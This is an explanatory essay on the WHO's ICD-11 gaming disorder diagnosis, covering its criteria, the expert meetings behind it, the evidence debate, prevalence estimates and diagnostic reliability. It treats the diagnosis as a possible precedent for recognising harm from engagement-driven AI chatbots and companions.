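# Gaming disorder in ICD-11 as a precedent for recognising harm from engagement-driven AI products

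## What did the WHO decide about gaming and internet use?

Gaming disorder is a mental health diagnosis for people who have lost control over how much they play video games and whose lives have suffered as a result. The World Health Organization (WHO) added it in ICD-11, the eleventh edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which WHO member states adopted in May 2019. Gaming and gambling are the only online activities that ICD-11 covers. It has no corresponding diagnosis for compulsive use of the internet in general, social media, smartphones or AI chatbots.

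### What an ICD entry does

The ICD is a catalogue of health conditions, each with a code. Doctors record the code for a patient's condition and hospitals pass it on, so health ministries can count cases and compare their figures with other countries'. ICD-11 has around 55,000 codes, according to *WHO releases new International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11)* (2018), a release notice carried by PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. More than 120 countries used the previous edition, ICD-10, according to UN Geneva's *WHO Press Conference* (2018). All 194 member states have agreed by treaty to report health information to the WHO in the ICD's terms. For mental disorders, the WHO also publishes a fuller version for clinicians, *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024), an 852-page manual for diagnosing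 them.

ICD codes are mainly for counting, but they also affect care and funding. Governments use them to organise clinical services and to define what care they must provide free or at a subsidy (Reed, First and colleagues, *Emerging experience with selected new categories in the ICD-11*, 2022). Insurers tie reimbursement to them. In many countries, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *When the fun stops* (2018), a health scheme will pay for treatment only if the patient has a recognised disorder, so whether a condition is listed can determine whether someone gets treatment.

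While ICD-11 was still a draft, a WHO spokesperson told the trade site GamesIndustry.biz that the gaming entry "includes only a clinical description and not prevention and treatment options". The WHO says countries take an entry into account when they plan health services, but they are not required to act on it. The treaty requires only that states report, so an entry puts no duty on manufacturers, including game publishers.

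According to the WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a new ICD category must be useful for the purposes the ICD serves, and there must be sufficient evidence that the health condition exists. Usefulness is partly administrative, so a category can meet the first requirement because clinics need a code for patients they already see.

### The definition of gaming disorder

The code for gaming disorder is 6C51. The current text, in the January 2026 version that a medical-coding site reproduces as Find-A-Code's *6C51 Gaming disorder*, describes a persistent or recurrent pattern of gaming, online or offline, with three features:

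1. impaired control over gaming, for example over when it starts, how often it happens, how long it lasts or when it stops;
2. increasing priority for gaming, to the point where it comes before other interests and daily activities;
3. continuation or escalation of gaming despite negative consequences.

A patient must show all three, and the pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in an important area of life, such as family, school or work. It should normally have been evident for at least 12 months, though a clinician may diagnose the disorder sooner if the patient meets every other requirement and the symptoms are severe. The clinical manual also requires that no other mental disorder, such as a manic episode, explains the gaming better and that no drug or medication is causing it.

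*Gaming disorder* (Hadinata, Saunders and Stephens, 2026), an article for Australian family doctors, describes Ben, a 22-year-old law student who took up World of Warcraft after a break-up two years earlier. At first he played only with friends and kept up his hiking and basketball. Over time he found it harder to stay away from the game (impaired control), gave up sleep, classes and coursework for it (priority), and kept playing as his marks fell and he failed exams (continuation despite harm). In a one-week diary he recorded ten hours of play on the Friday night and eleven on the Saturday. He meets the definition, and because he was also drinking 12 to 24 cans of beer a day, the three doctors want him assessed for alcohol use disorder as well.

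The definition of gaming disorder sets no number of hours, so Ben's hours, though startling, are not what qualifies him. Henrietta Bowden-Jones, who ran Britain's National Problem Gambling Clinic, made this point to the Royal College of Psychiatrists using a comparison to football. She said five hours a day would be fine for a child who still did their homework and went to school, but missing a year of school would not be. The definition does not require tolerance (needing more play for the same effect) or withdrawal either. The clinical manual mentions cravings, longer or harder sessions and bad temper when the gaming stops only as additional features that patients may show.

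The WHO's wording on harm is not quite consistent. Under the main entry, either marked distress or significant impairment is enough. The WHO's *Addictive behaviours* (2020), a set of questions and answers for the public, mentions only significant impairment, as does the subentry for mainly online play in Find-A-Code's *6C51.0 Gaming disorder, predominantly online*. A player who is miserable about gaming but still holds down a job would fit the main entry but not the narrower wording. The broader reading is probably right, since the clinical manual also accepts distress or impairment, but most public discussion of the diagnosis has used the stricter version.

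The 12-month period is flexible. The clinical manual gives it as an example of "an extended period of time", and six months as an example of what may be enough in a severe case. In 2018 the Royal College complained that nobody had defined "severe". The manual now gives some guidance on this, describing gaming that goes on for days at a time without respite or has major effects on functioning or health, but it still leaves a lot to the clinician's judgement.

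### The neighbouring entries and the gap beside them

ICD-11 puts gaming disorder in a small group called disorders due to addictive behaviours. These are syndromes that develop from "repetitive rewarding behaviours other than the use of dependence-producing substances", in the wording of Find-A-Code's *Disorders due to addictive behaviours*. The group has four codes:

- 6C50, gambling disorder
- 6C51, gaming disorder
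- 6C5Y, other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours
- 6C5Z, disorders due to addictive behaviours, unspecified

The WHO modelled its definition of gaming disorder on gambling disorder, and the two definitions are essentially identical apart from the activity. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, report critics' complaint that the WHO carried the gambling criteria over without clear justification, so that the diagnoses differ only in that a gambler stakes money in the hope of gain. Gamers stake things too, including time and sometimes money, and may hope for prizes or fame. It can be hard to tell where one diagnosis stops and the other starts in a patient who both games and gambles.

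ICD-11 lists hazardous gaming (QE22) separately from mental disorders. Find-A-Code's *QE22 Hazardous gaming* defines it as a pattern of gaming that "appreciably increases the risk" of physical or mental harm to the player or to people nearby. The risk may come from the amount of time spent gaming, neglect of other activities, or risky behaviour associated with gaming. Saunders (2025), in *Alcohol, Drugs and Addictive Behaviors in ICD-11*, classes it as a health risk factor, alongside hazardous gambling. A clinician can use the code for someone who needs attention and advice but does not meet the requirements for gaming disorder.

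The third code in the list, 6C5Y, is the residual category for addictive behaviours that have no diagnosis of their own. The WHO has written almost nothing about it. Find-A-Code's *6C5Y Other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours* contains only the title and a synonym that repeats it, with no definition, list of features or duration, so clinicians have to rely on the description of the whole group. Researchers have proposed several behaviours for the category. *Problematic Internet Use* (Fineberg, Grant and colleagues, 2025) mentions online pornography viewing, shopping and social media use, with the online activity named as a specifier, and *Online Behavioral Addictions* (Potenza, 2025) also suggests social media use. A doctor who wanted to record compulsive chatbot use as an addictive behaviour would also have to use this code.

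ICD-11 has no entry for internet, social media or smartphone addiction, and no hazardous-use entry for any of them. "Problematic internet use", which Fineberg and colleagues use to cover all of these, is a research term, not an ICD-11 diagnosis. According to its *Inclusion of "gaming disorder" in ICD-11* (2018), the WHO had been working on excessive use of the internet, computers and smartphones since 2014. That work led to a diagnosis only for gaming, because the WHO's experts judged the data on the other behaviours too limited.

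The WHO placed compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, also new in ICD-11, among the impulse control disorders rather than the addictive ones. Reed and colleagues report that this was deliberate, because the evidence for an addiction model was not strong enough. The WHO can therefore recognise that a group of patients needs care without calling their condition an addiction.

### The American manual

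The United States has a second system, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) of the American Psychiatric Association. Its fifth edition, published in 2013, listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition for further study, not as a formal diagnosis. The current text revision, DSM-5-TR, still lists it that way, according to the review *Internet Gaming Addiction in Children and Adolescents*.

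The proposed criteria also differ from ICD-11, which requires impaired control. A patient needs any five of nine criteria within 12 months, including preoccupation with games, withdrawal, tolerance, failed attempts to cut down, deceiving others and playing to escape a bad mood. Someone who has never tried and failed to stop could therefore meet five criteria by thinking about games all day, getting irritable without them, needing ever longer sessions, lying about them and playing to escape a bad mood.

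Musetti and colleagues review a comparison in which ICD-11 had a higher threshold than the American proposal, mainly because it emphasises impairment. They also note an argument that deception and escapism are poor criteria, since keen players who are not addicted often report both. A stricter definition may, however, miss some people with real problems. As its name suggests, the American proposal focuses on internet games, while ICD-11 covers both online and offline play.

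American clinicians do not yet have the ICD-11 diagnosis, though they eventually will. The United States uses its own modified edition of the ICD, and as of February 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had not set a date for the American version of ICD-11 (NADD, *DMID 2 Addendum Intro and Update*, 2026).

### From draft to effect

According to Musetti and colleagues, gaming disorder entered the public draft of ICD-11 in 2015. The news reached the general press in the last week of 2017, when Mukherjee (2017) reported in *Fortune*, in *Can't Stop Gaming?*, that the WHO was preparing to add the disorder. The draft already had the three features of the final text.

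On 18 June 2018 the WHO released ICD-11 as an "advance preview" to give countries time to plan, translate and train staff. The diagnosis of gaming disorder was therefore public but not yet official.

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, adopted ICD-11 in May 2019. Most accounts, including the WHO's own, give the date as 25 May, but the resolution is dated 28 May. According to Dx Revision Watch's *Seventy-second World Health Assembly (WHA72) opened Monday, 20 May 2019* (2019), a committee passed the draft without amendments on Saturday 25 May, after statements from around 30 member states. The full Assembly met on the 28th. The resolution, *Eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases* (2019), does not mention gaming. The member states adopted the classification as a whole, so their vote is weak evidence of what any one government thought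 about gaming disorder.

ICD-11 came into effect on 1 January 2022, and the reporting of health statistics under it began that day. The resolution gave countries at least five years, until the start of 2027, to make the transition, and longer if they need it. Until then, they can keep compiling their statistics with an older edition. The WHO did not publish the clinical manual until March 2024. The list of addictive behaviours could still change, because the resolution provides for regular updates and a report in 2032 on whether ICD-11 needs revision.

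### Labels for patients and labels for products

Gaming disorder is a diagnostic category, a label for a patient's condition that is used in treatment, statistics and insurance. A regulatory category is a legal label for a product, feature or practice, and it triggers duties or penalties. Both can concern the same harm but have quite different consequences, because different people have to act on them.

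Players of some games can buy randomised rewards called loot boxes. Hadinata and colleagues cite revenue of US$15 billion from them in 2020, and evidence that the design leads people to overspend. A doctor may diagnose gaming disorder in a player who cannot stop buying loot boxes, if the rest of the definition fits. The player may then get therapy, but the diagnosis does not stop the publisher from selling them. A law that treated loot boxes as gambling would apply to the publisher whether or not any player was ill, but it would not provide treatment. Fineberg and colleagues address diagnosis and regulation separately in their recommendations on internet use. They recommend reliable data as the basis for diagnostic criteria, and they call for governments to require age-appropriate design from technology companies.

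The same distinction applies to engagement-driven AI products, meaning AI systems that a company trains, designs or sells so that people use them more often or for longer. These include many AI companions, which are chatbots that take on a lasting persona and offer friendship, romance or emotional support. ICD-11 has no entry for people who cannot stop using engagement-driven AI products, and adding one would place no duty on the companies that make them.

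## Why did gaming get a diagnosis when internet use did not?

The WHO first convened experts in August 2014 to discuss excessive use of the internet, computers and smartphones, with gaming as one activity among many. By the end of 2015, the draft of ICD-11 had an entry for gaming and none for internet use. Two judgements account for most of that change. The experts chose to define disorders by what people do, regardless of the device or network they use. They also concluded that gaming was the only newer online behaviour with enough evidence to count as an addictive disorder. Participants have explained both judgements in print, though briefly and mostly after the event.

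### Tokyo, 2014

The first meeting ran from 27 to 29 August 2014 in Tokyo. The WHO organised it with the Kurihama Medical and Addiction Centre, a hospital that had started Japan's first programme for internet addiction in 2011, according to a feature in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* (2019). Kurihama helped pay for the meeting, and its director, Susumu Higuchi, chaired it.

The proceedings, WHO's *Public Health Implications of Excessive Use of the Internet* (2015), cover games, gambling, pornography, social media, shopping, smartphone apps, and even televisions and e-books. They list possible harms ranging from eyestrain to cyberbullying and marital breakdown.

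It was not settled whether excessive internet use was a disorder in its own right, with a single clinical picture, or whether the internet was only a "vector", a channel for separate activities that can each become harmful. In a background paper, Sophia Achab, who runs a behavioural addiction programme at the University Hospital of Geneva, and her colleagues took the second view. They argued that people do such different things online that it makes no sense to treat problematic use as one condition.

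The data were too poor to decide the matter. Estimates of how many people had an internet-related disorder ran from 0 to 90%, depending on the country, the age group and the method. Researchers had at least 21 questionnaires for excessive internet use, but these could only flag people who might have a problem, because there was no agreed diagnosis. Counting hours did not help much either, since someone may be online all day for work. The participants concluded that they had too little evidence to suggest diagnostic guidelines, including for gaming.

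Gaming and gambling were the behaviours that researchers had studied most and described best. Much of what they knew about the course of "internet use disorders" came from gamers. There was much less work on social networking, and estimates of addiction ranged from 1.6% of university students in Nigeria to 34% in China. But several participants insisted that disorders beyond gaming and gambling would need treatment in the coming years. "Internet use disorder" was still a candidate for ICD-11 when the meeting closed.

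### Seoul, Hong Kong and Istanbul

The Tokyo participants planned a second meeting, in Seoul in 2015, on the scope of the problem and priorities for research, but the agenda seems to have changed. WHO's *Public health implications of excessive use of the Internet* (2018) describes the Seoul meeting as being about classification and clinical descriptions, with ICD-11 in view. It says the meeting worked within the framework of "disorders due to addictive behaviours", the heading under which gaming disorder now appears. Musetti and colleagues report that gaming disorder entered the public draft in 2015.

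The scope therefore narrowed in the 16 months after Tokyo, most likely in Seoul. The best account of the decision is *Gaming disorder* (Saunders, Hao and colleagues, 2017), written by people who took part in the meetings, including Vladimir Poznyak, the WHO official who coordinated the work. It explains the decision but does not date it. The experts set out to identify which devices cause harm, and which content people reach through them. They agreed almost unanimously that electronic games were the greatest concern, especially online games. They concluded that the addictive stimulus was the content and the rewarding interaction, not the internet itself, so they decided to define disorders by content and behaviour, "such as gaming, pornography/sexting, and gambling".

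Pornography use, shopping and social networking are also behaviours, but none of them got its own diagnosis. Compulsive sexual behaviour disorder can cover pornography use, but the WHO classed it as an impulse control disorder. Classifying by behaviour rather than medium explains why ICD-11 has no internet diagnosis, but not why gaming was the only new addictive disorder. The WHO based that decision on the amount of evidence. Saunders, Hao and colleagues put off the other online activities until "more information becomes available".

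The third meeting, in Hong Kong in September 2016, dealt with prevention and treatment policy. Higuchi and colleagues reported on a trial of the draft criteria with patients who had sought treatment. The Turkish Green Crescent Society, an anti-addiction charity, hosted the fourth meeting in Istanbul from 29 November to 1 December 2017. It covered the "conceptual and clinical validity" of gaming and gambling disorders, and doctors from several countries presented cases. By then the WHO was describing the theme as "addictive behaviours", with no mention of computers or smartphones.

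Musetti and colleagues count 66 experts from 25 countries across the four meetings, and they credit the whole series with building the rationale for the draft entry. But if gaming disorder was in the draft in 2015, the Hong Kong and Istanbul meetings could test or defend the entry but could not have prompted it. That order is not improper, since drafts are meant to be tested, but it means the choice of gaming rested on what the experts knew by 2015, about a year after they had said in Tokyo that they knew too little to propose guidelines.

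### The reasons on record

WHO officials gave fairly consistent reasons in 2018 and 2019. Shekhar Saxena, who directed the mental health department, cited scientific evidence and "the need and the demand for treatment" in FOX 13 Seattle's *Compulsive gaming now considered a mental health disorder* (2018). Poznyak cited scientific evidence, clinical records and trends in treatment demand in different countries in GamesIndustry.biz's *WHO expert defends gaming disorder listing*. The WHO had commissioned reviews of published studies but had run no studies of its own. It had not consulted the games industry because it wanted to keep commercial interests out of the process. Poznyak said the WHO's experts were unanimous, but he accepted that this was not a consensus of all researchers.

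There is a large, separate dispute over whether the published research was good enough. Treatment demand is easier to check, because some of the clinics have released their numbers. Saunders, Hao and colleagues give figures for a Hong Kong centre, and the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization* gives them for Kurihama and Geneva.

| Clinic | People with internet-related problems | Gaming as the main problem |
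|---|---|---|
| Kurihama, Japan (2019) | 269 | 241 (90%) |
| Tung Wah centre, Hong Kong (2012 to 2017) | 308 | 63% |
| University Hospital of Geneva (2019) | 110 | 43 (39%) |

In Japan and Hong Kong, "internet addiction" mostly meant gaming, so a gaming diagnosis would cover most of the people asking for help. In Geneva it would miss the majority, since Achab's patients also include people with online gambling and pornography problems. The numbers for Japan and Geneva date from after the decision, so they are only a rough guide to what the experts saw in 2015.

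Clinic numbers are also biased, because they count only the people who came or whose parents brought them, and a hospital known for treating gamers will attract gamers. Several of the experts ran such clinics and had seen very ill patients first-hand, such as a 22-year-old man in Geneva who played for 18 hours a day and developed blood clots in his legs. This experience probably also made gaming look like a larger share of internet-related problems than it was.

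Still, treatment demand is a better argument for an ICD entry than for a scientific claim about addiction, because usefulness is one of the WHO's tests for a new category. In *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, Rumpf, Achab and colleagues (2018) defended the decision on these grounds, saying it was based on clinical evidence and public health needs.

### Reasons that have to be inferred

A popular explanation is that gaming is a clearly defined activity that people can do online or offline. The final text fits this well, with separate codes for mainly online and mainly offline play. It is also a sensible rule for classification, since a disorder that persists without an internet connection is not a disorder of internet use. The decision to classify by content and behaviour is on record, but the idea that offline play helped gaming's case is a fairly safe inference. Saxena and Poznyak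 did not give it as a reason, and WHO's 2018 statement on the inclusion of gaming disorder mentions the online and offline variants only as a description.

The American diagnostic manual probably influenced the WHO's decision too. It listed internet gaming disorder for further study but left out internet addiction because there were too few data. The Tokyo participants knew this, and Poznyak later cited the listing as a sign that the disorder was already a clinical reality. Nobody at the WHO has said that the manual was decisive.

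Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at the Oxford Internet Institute and a leading critic of the diagnosis, gives a less flattering explanation. In an interview for *Imagine having a debate about addiction to glass bottles* (Sutton, 2021), he said that "it all started with the internet" and a belief that online behaviours are bad. In his account, online games were spreading at the same time and were the easiest thing to see because they looked like the same thing in different countries. The Tokyo proceedings lend this some support, because governments had already singled out gaming from the rest of the internet before the WHO did. The national policies that participants discussed there were mostly about games. China had a system that stopped awarding players points after five hours, and South Korea made companies block under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m.

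Those governments' concern about gaming is well documented, but there is no comparable evidence that it decided the outcome. Saunders, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the WHO called the meetings in response to the concerns of member countries. They also complain that none of the academics who objected to the draft was based in Asia, where, in their view, the problem was most common. Sutton's interview refers to a reply received by another critic, Chris Ferguson of Stetson University, which mentioned "enormous pressure" to include the disorder. Poznyak denied that "moral panic" had any influence, but he was talking about media stories, not governments.

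When Przybylski asked the WHO for its reasoning in 2021, it replied that documenting and communicating that reasoning would be "challenging if not impossible". This seems inconsistent with Poznyak's list of reviews and clinical records. Perhaps the WHO can name the kinds of evidence its experts used but cannot show how they weighed them, which is what a critic would most want to know.

### "I'm not creating a precedent"

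When the WHO released ICD-11 in June 2018, Poznyak told CNN, "I'm not creating a precedent" (*WHO classifies 'gaming disorder' as mental health condition*). He said the WHO had followed "the trends, the developments" in populations and in the profession. His remark raises the question of how far gaming disorder can serve as a precedent for social media or chatbots.

In context, Poznyak's remark about precedent is mainly a claim that the WHO was recognising a condition doctors already treated, not inventing one. Achab's clinic in Geneva had indeed been seeing gamers since 2007, and Kurihama since 2011. Nor was gaming the first behaviour to become a psychiatric diagnosis, since the American manual had included pathological gambling in 1980. But that manual had listed gaming only as a subject for further study. The WHO's was the first of the two main classification systems to make it a full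 diagnosis, and in that narrower sense Poznyak was setting a precedent.

Poznyak's remark does not rule out later diagnoses for social media use or shopping, though it can sound as if it does. He also co-wrote Saunders, Hao and colleagues' paper, which calls it imperative to examine shopping, pornography and social networking, including any disorders related to their use. Researchers including Fineberg, Demetrovics and colleagues (2024), in *Global action on problematic usage of the internet*, have already proposed using ICD-11's residual category for compulsive shopping and problematic social media use.

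The WHO did set a precedent for procedure. If its method is to follow the profession, any other behaviour can take the same route, given clinics with patients, published cases and an activity that doctors can agree on. The route is slow, as gamers had been seeking treatment in Geneva for 12 years when the World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11. Compulsive chatbot use would run into the same difficulty as internet use, because people use chatbots for homework, computer code and company, and the term "chatbot use" does not distinguish between these. Heavy use of an AI companion is much easier to describe as a single behaviour.

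### A medium or a behaviour?

The objection to "internet addiction" is older than ICD-11. In 2000, Mark Griffiths, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University, was already distinguishing devices from the content that people reach through them. A man who bets on his phone every night has a gambling problem, and without the phone he might go to a casino. A diagnosis of internet addiction would group him with a woman who cannot stop buying clothes online, because both use the internet, and it would tell a therapist very little about either. Demetrovics, Czakó and colleagues accept much of this in *Are you on the internet or using screen-based devices* (2025), and add that some online activities have stronger links with poor mental health than others, a difference that a single label hides.

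Przybylski applies the same argument to gaming. He compares the debate to one about addiction to glass bottles in which nobody asks what is in the bottle. A video game can be a ten-minute puzzle or an all-night team campaign, and the ICD-11 entry does not distinguish between them. His objection is fair, because the difference between a medium and a behaviour is one of degree. Gaming is closer to a behaviour than internet use is, but it is still partly a medium.

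Demetrovics and colleagues offer the first of two defences of the broader term. They argue that different online problems have a lot in common, including accompanying disorders, weaknesses in self-control and the treatments that seem to work. They compare "problematic usage of the internet" to "anxiety disorder", an umbrella term for social anxiety, panic disorder and others. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that internet use should itself be a diagnosis. Doctors diagnose panic disorder or social anxiety, and the umbrella term is the name of the group. ICD-11 already has a group for disorders due to addictive behaviours. On this analogy, internet use would be a heading for screening and research, with the diagnoses underneath it.

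The other reply is that platforms shape how people use them. Companies build in infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, all of which encourage people to come back. Social media feeds also change according to what each user lingers on. If design drives some of the excessive use, the medium is part of the problem, and it is wrong to look only at the user's behaviour.

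This is the stronger reply, but it does not justify returning to the broad category of "internet use". Video services have autoplay and feeds have infinite scrolling, but an online bank has neither. The argument supports looking at particular products and features, which is a finer division than the WHO made. It also fits the view of the WHO's experts, who had located the addictive stimulus partly in the interaction itself. It mostly changes who should act. A patient's symptoms are the same whether or not a designer encouraged them, but a designer's part in them is a reason to regulate the design.

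### The Lancet Psychiatry Commission

The argument resumed in November 2026, when an international commission of experts published a report in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. The commission asked governments to recognise problematic internet use as a global public health problem and to regulate the design features that keep people online. The term covers gaming and social media, along with compulsive shopping, information seeking and health searches ("cyberchondria"), and some online sexual behaviour. The condition may affect more than 10% of the world's population, according to *Problematic internet use* (2026), a summary from Eötvös Loránd University, one of the universities involved. The commission also wants stronger protection for children and more rights for users, and it considers the evidence good enough to act on despite the gaps.

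When the report came out, José César Perales, a professor of experimental psychology at the University of Granada, responded in SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet...* (2026). He wrote that the internet is an ecosystem, not an activity, and compared speaking of its problematic use to speaking of "problematic use of the urban environment". He worries that a generic category would make serious conditions such as gambling disorder seem trivial by grouping them with much milder ones.

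The comparison works as an argument about diagnosis. It also weakens the 10% figure, which counts people with very different problems, including gamers and gamblers whom ICD-11 already covers. The university's summary itself treats the figure as hard to estimate because studies use different definitions. The comparison is a much weaker argument against regulation. Cities limit betting shops, bars and late-night noise without a diagnosis for harmful use of cities, and governments could restrict autoplay in the same way.

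Perales also objected that the commission had not followed the standard recommendations for choosing a representative panel and had left out important researchers who might have been sceptical. His objection has some support. Of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 announcement of the commission, six (Fineberg, Demetrovics, Potenza, Achab, Bowden-Jones and Stein) had also signed Rumpf and colleagues' 2018 defence of gaming disorder. Potenza had been at the Tokyo meeting, and Achab had written for it. The signatories did not necessarily write the final report, and people who have worked on a subject for years will naturally turn up on its committees. But a critic of the WHO's decision on gaming would have found few allies among the signatories.

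He complains that the commission reviewed the literature selectively and claimed, without basis, wide agreement that an addiction model fits internet use, though he allows that it may fit gambling. The commission seems to have been more careful than this suggests, at least on cause and effect, as it accepts that poor mental health may lead to heavy internet use as well as result from it.

The two sides also read ICD-11 differently. Fineberg, Demetrovics and colleagues describe online gambling, online gaming and compulsive sexual behaviour as types of problematic internet use that the WHO has recognised. Perales says the WHO recognised them as behaviours that can be pathological online or offline. Perales's reading fits the history of the meetings better, because the experts considered the internet as the basis for a diagnosis and decided against it.

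## Was the evidence for gaming disorder good enough?

On 9 November 2016, two and a half years before the WHO's member states adopted the diagnosis, 26 researchers wrote to its mental health advisory group asking it to take gaming disorder out of the draft. *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017) reproduced their letter. Ten commentaries followed, most of them in favour of the diagnosis. *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* (van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues, 2018), written by many of the same critics with new co-signatories, asked the WHO to postpone the diagnosis. Rumpf and colleagues, who included the WHO's Vladimir Poznyak, replied in July 2018.

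Both sides accepted that some people who play heavily have serious problems. They disagreed about whether gaming caused those problems, and whether a new diagnosis would help these people more than it would harm other players.

### Criteria borrowed from drug addiction

The critics' most specific complaint was about symptoms. Researchers had applied the criteria for drug and gambling addiction to games, and several of those criteria also describe ordinary keen players. Someone who loves a game thinks about it a lot, plays to cheer up, and may lie to a parent about how late they played. Aarseth and colleagues argued that such criteria have low specificity, meaning they pick out many people who are well.

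This complaint applies much more to the American proposal, which counts all three habits as criteria, than to ICD-11, which requires none of them.

Later work mostly supported the critics on the symptoms. In *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder*, Calvo-Castro, King and colleagues (2021) put both sets of criteria to 29 international experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel rates each item repeatedly until enough members agree. Over three rounds, the experts judged whether each criterion identifies the disorder, is useful in the clinic and predicts how a patient will fare. They rated tolerance and deception poorly on all three. They also thought that neither tolerance nor playing to escape a bad mood could distinguish problem gaming from healthy gaming. They rated the ICD-11 requirements highly, except for reduced interest in other activities. Musetti and colleagues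 suggest that this requirement did poorly because interest in other activities varies so much among healthy people.

A Delphi study measures agreement, so its result depends on whom the researchers ask. Of the paper's 40 authors, 24 had signed Rumpf and colleagues' defence of the diagnosis, and two (Adriano Schimmenti and Vladan Starcevic) had signed the critics' letter. If the panel had a similar balance, its approval of the WHO's wording is not surprising. The panel's rejection of some of the American criteria is stronger evidence, because some of these experts had based their own questionnaires on those criteria.

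*Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence from users, though of social media rather than games. The study surveyed 2,761 students in Valencia and Madrid using two popular questionnaires. Students who reported failed attempts to cut down, withdrawal, conflict and use to change their mood tended to be more depressed, anxious and lonely. Salience (having the activity constantly on one's mind) and tolerance showed the opposite pattern and were associated with higher life satisfaction. A total score therefore adds signs of enthusiasm to signs of trouble. Whether use to change mood is a warning sign is still unsettled, since it counted as one here but the Delphi panel had rejected it for gaming.

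### A thin research base

The critics thought most of the published research too poor to support any diagnosis. Van Rooij and colleagues pointed to a single survey of schoolchildren in Singapore that had produced at least 19 publications without proper cross-referencing, so readers could easily mistake one study for many. They knew of only three papers, out of dozens in the field, that shared their data. Few researchers had registered their analysis plans in advance, which makes it hard to tell a planned test from a pattern noticed afterwards. Most participants were healthy students or volunteers from gaming forums, and most studies surveyed them only once. Teenagers who tick extreme answers for fun can also inflate the apparent number of addicts.

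Their argument from article counts was weaker. They searched a psychology database, found 149 articles on video game addiction, 229 on food addiction and 117 on sex addiction, and concluded that the WHO had no good reason to single out games. But the same search found only 71 articles on "gambling addiction", although a gambling diagnosis was long established by then, so the counts mostly reflect which phrases researchers prefer.

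Rumpf and colleagues thought earlier commentaries had dealt with the complaints about method, so they looked at who was making them rather than going through them one by one. Many critics came from media psychology, game studies and communication science, while supporters came mainly from psychiatry and public health, and scientists tend to discount evidence that goes against their preconceptions. This may explain the disagreement, but it applies to supporters too, since psychiatrists meet only the gamers who are ill. Anyone can also see, without clinical training, that 19 papers rest on one survey.

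Their positive evidence came from clinics. Specialised services for internet-related disorders in Germany increased fourfold between 2008 and 2015. A Hong Kong centre had over 60% more gaming cases in 2016 than in 2015, and 87% of the Swiss institutions in one survey saw a need for training on the problem. These figures are good evidence that more people were asking for help, but poor evidence about what was wrong with them. The German figure also counts services rather than patients.

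### How many players have it?

Estimates of prevalence vary widely. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* (Nagata, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) summarises 51 reviews and puts the rate at 6 to 10% of adolescents and young adults, with low-to-moderate certainty. One of those reviews, from 2021, pooled 53 studies and got 3.05% worldwide. Including only the studies with more careful sampling lowered the figure to 1.96%, but with a confidence interval from 0.19% to 17.12%. Another review pooled 96 samples of young adults with rates from 0 to 63%, and only nine of the samples were high quality. According to the Royal College of Psychiatrists, Henrietta Bowden-Jones, who supported the diagnosis, guessed in 2018 that good screening would find the disorder in less than 1% of the population.

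Much of the variation comes from the definition. Nogueira-López, Rial-Boubeta and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of problematic Internet use and problematic gaming in Spanish adolescents*, scored the same 41,507 pupils for problematic gaming in two ways. The American-style rate included pupils with any four of seven symptoms. The ICD-style rate was based only on the questions closest to the WHO's three features and included only pupils with all three.

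| | American-style scoring | ICD-style scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Problematic gaming | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Problematic internet use | 33% | 2.98% |

The change in scoring cut the gaming rate by about two-fifths and the internet rate by more than nine-tenths. A definition that makes a third of Spanish teenagers problem users over-pathologises them, treating normal behaviour as illness. The lower rates are more believable, but they are not diagnoses either, because nobody interviewed the pupils and the proxy for impaired control over gaming was whether *other people* had tried and failed to reduce a pupil's play.

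Even a fairly accurate questionnaire will overstate how common a rare condition is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 players have gaming disorder. A questionnaire catches 90% of them (18) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 (49). It flags 67 players, of whom only 18 (about 27%) have the disorder. A researcher who counted everyone flagged as a case would report a prevalence of 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%.

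Now suppose that 1,000 people at a gaming clinic fill in the same questionnaire, and that half of them have the disorder. It correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 25, so about 95% of those flagged have the disorder. This probably explains some of the disagreement between the two camps, since the same questionnaire can be reliable for a clinician and nearly useless for a survey researcher.

The 49 healthy players in the first example would probably include many who play intensely without coming to harm. Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies that put such "highly engaged" players at between 1.1% and 10.9% of gamers. Joël Billieux, a psychologist who worked with the WHO's experts and was the last-named author of the Delphi study, had argued in 2017 that these players do not meet the ICD-11 definition, because it requires functional impairment, however long someone plays. He is right about the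 definition, and a doctor who applied it would clear most of the 49, but a school or a worried parent with only the questionnaire would not. Van Rooij and colleagues expected the label to spread well beyond clinics in this way.

### Do doctors agree, and does the disorder last?

The definition's protection depends on doctors applying it consistently. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinical Consistency and Utility of ICD-11 Diagnostic Guidelines for Gaming Disorder*, began testing this in China in August 2019, three months after the World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11. They screened 1,107 students aged 15 to 18 from a vocational school and interviewed 200, most of whom had high scores for internet addiction. Seven psychiatrists worked in varying pairs. One interviewed the student while the other observed, and each then diagnosed the student independently.

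The two psychiatrists agreed on 156 of the 200 students (78%). Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since most of the students were healthy. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.545 for the ICD-11 entry, which counts as moderate, and 0.622 for the American criteria. The lead interviewers diagnosed gaming disorder in 29 students, while the observers, who heard the same answers, diagnosed it in 57.

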